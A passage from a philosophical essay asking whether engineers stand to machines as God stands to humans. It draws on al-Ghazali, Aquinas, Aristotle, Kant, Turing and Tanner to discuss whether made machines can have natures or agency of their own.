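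The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali held that an agent must have will, free choice and knowledge. By that definition, a machine would be an agent only figuratively, as fire is. In the Qur'an, Jesus shapes a bird from clay and breathes into it, and it comes alive by God's permission. Someone who reads the story as a general rule could say that engineers may shape whatever they like, but whether the result ever lives or acts depends on God.

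### Is God to humans as humans are to machines?

Xu's account uses the proportion "God is to humans as humans are to machines." If it held exactly, whatever theists say about human agency under God would also apply to machines under their makers. The table compares the two relations, taking God as classical theists describe him.

| | God and human beings | Engineers and machines |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker starts from | Nothing | Silicon, electricity and text that other people wrote |
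| Where the powers come from | God gives them | Nature supplies them, and engineers arrange them |
| After the making | God keeps people in existence at every moment | A machine can outlast its makers |
| What the maker knows | Everything about the creature | Some of what the machine will do |
| Why the maker makes it | Generosity, without any need | Usually some need of the maker's |

An occasionalist would reject the comparison between engineers' power over machines and God's power over people. If God alone causes things, he produces the words on the screen as directly as he moves the engineer's fingers, and the engineer has no power over the machine.

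Other theists can accept that engineers really cause things, but they will stress the first two rows. Aquinas himself used the saw to show how much human making differs from divine creation. He argued that no creature could help God create, even as an instrument, because an instrument contributes by acting on a material, as a saw does when it cuts wood. When God creates from nothing, there is no material for an instrument to act on.

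This difference is real if theists are right about God, but it may not affect agency. Aristotle gives one reason to think it does. He reports the remark that if someone planted a wooden bed and it sprouted, wood would come up and not a bed. The bed has no nature of its own, only the wood's nature and a shape that a carpenter gave it. Kant similarly said, in a passage that Scherz and Green's contributors quote, that an organism forms its own materials while a machine has only the power to move. If only God can give a thing a nature, engineers can't make anything that acts by its own nature.

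But Aquinas thought that people can sometimes use natural powers to make things with a nature of their own, such as bread. The baker only mixes flour with water and puts the dough in the fire, yet Aquinas considered bread a new kind of substance, not just flour in a new shape. So a product doesn't necessarily lack a nature just because engineers made it by rearranging what exists. An argument that computers lack natures would have to rest on something particular to them, perhaps that they don't maintain themselves as organisms do.

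Parents don't create from nothing either, yet their children become full agents. The Catholic answer is that God creates each child's soul directly. On this view, a child differs from a robot because of what God does, not how its makers work. Replying in 1950 to the objection that machines can't think because they have no souls, Alan Turing suggested that people who build thinking machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do. Both would be instruments of God's will, providing homes for the souls he creates. A theist may doubt that God would put a soul in a computer, but the reason for doubt can't be that engineers used existing materials.

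Creation from nothing may still matter in another way. Tanner argued that God and creatures don't compete because God is not one more thing in the world. An engineer is one more thing in the world, and when he determines exactly what a program will do, as the developers of Robodebt did, he leaves nothing for the program to determine. A theist can therefore say without contradiction that people are free even though God causes everything, while a machine controlled by an engineer is a mere tool.

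This defence depends on Tanner's claim, which is hard to understand in cases like the returned wallet. It also applies only where the engineer is in control. Developers now often increase what a system can do without settling what it will do, which makes them a little more like Tanner's God than a carpenter is. But to give the Hugging Face agents these abilities, their developers had to give up knowing how the agents would use them, and classical theists don't believe that God ever gives up such knowledge.
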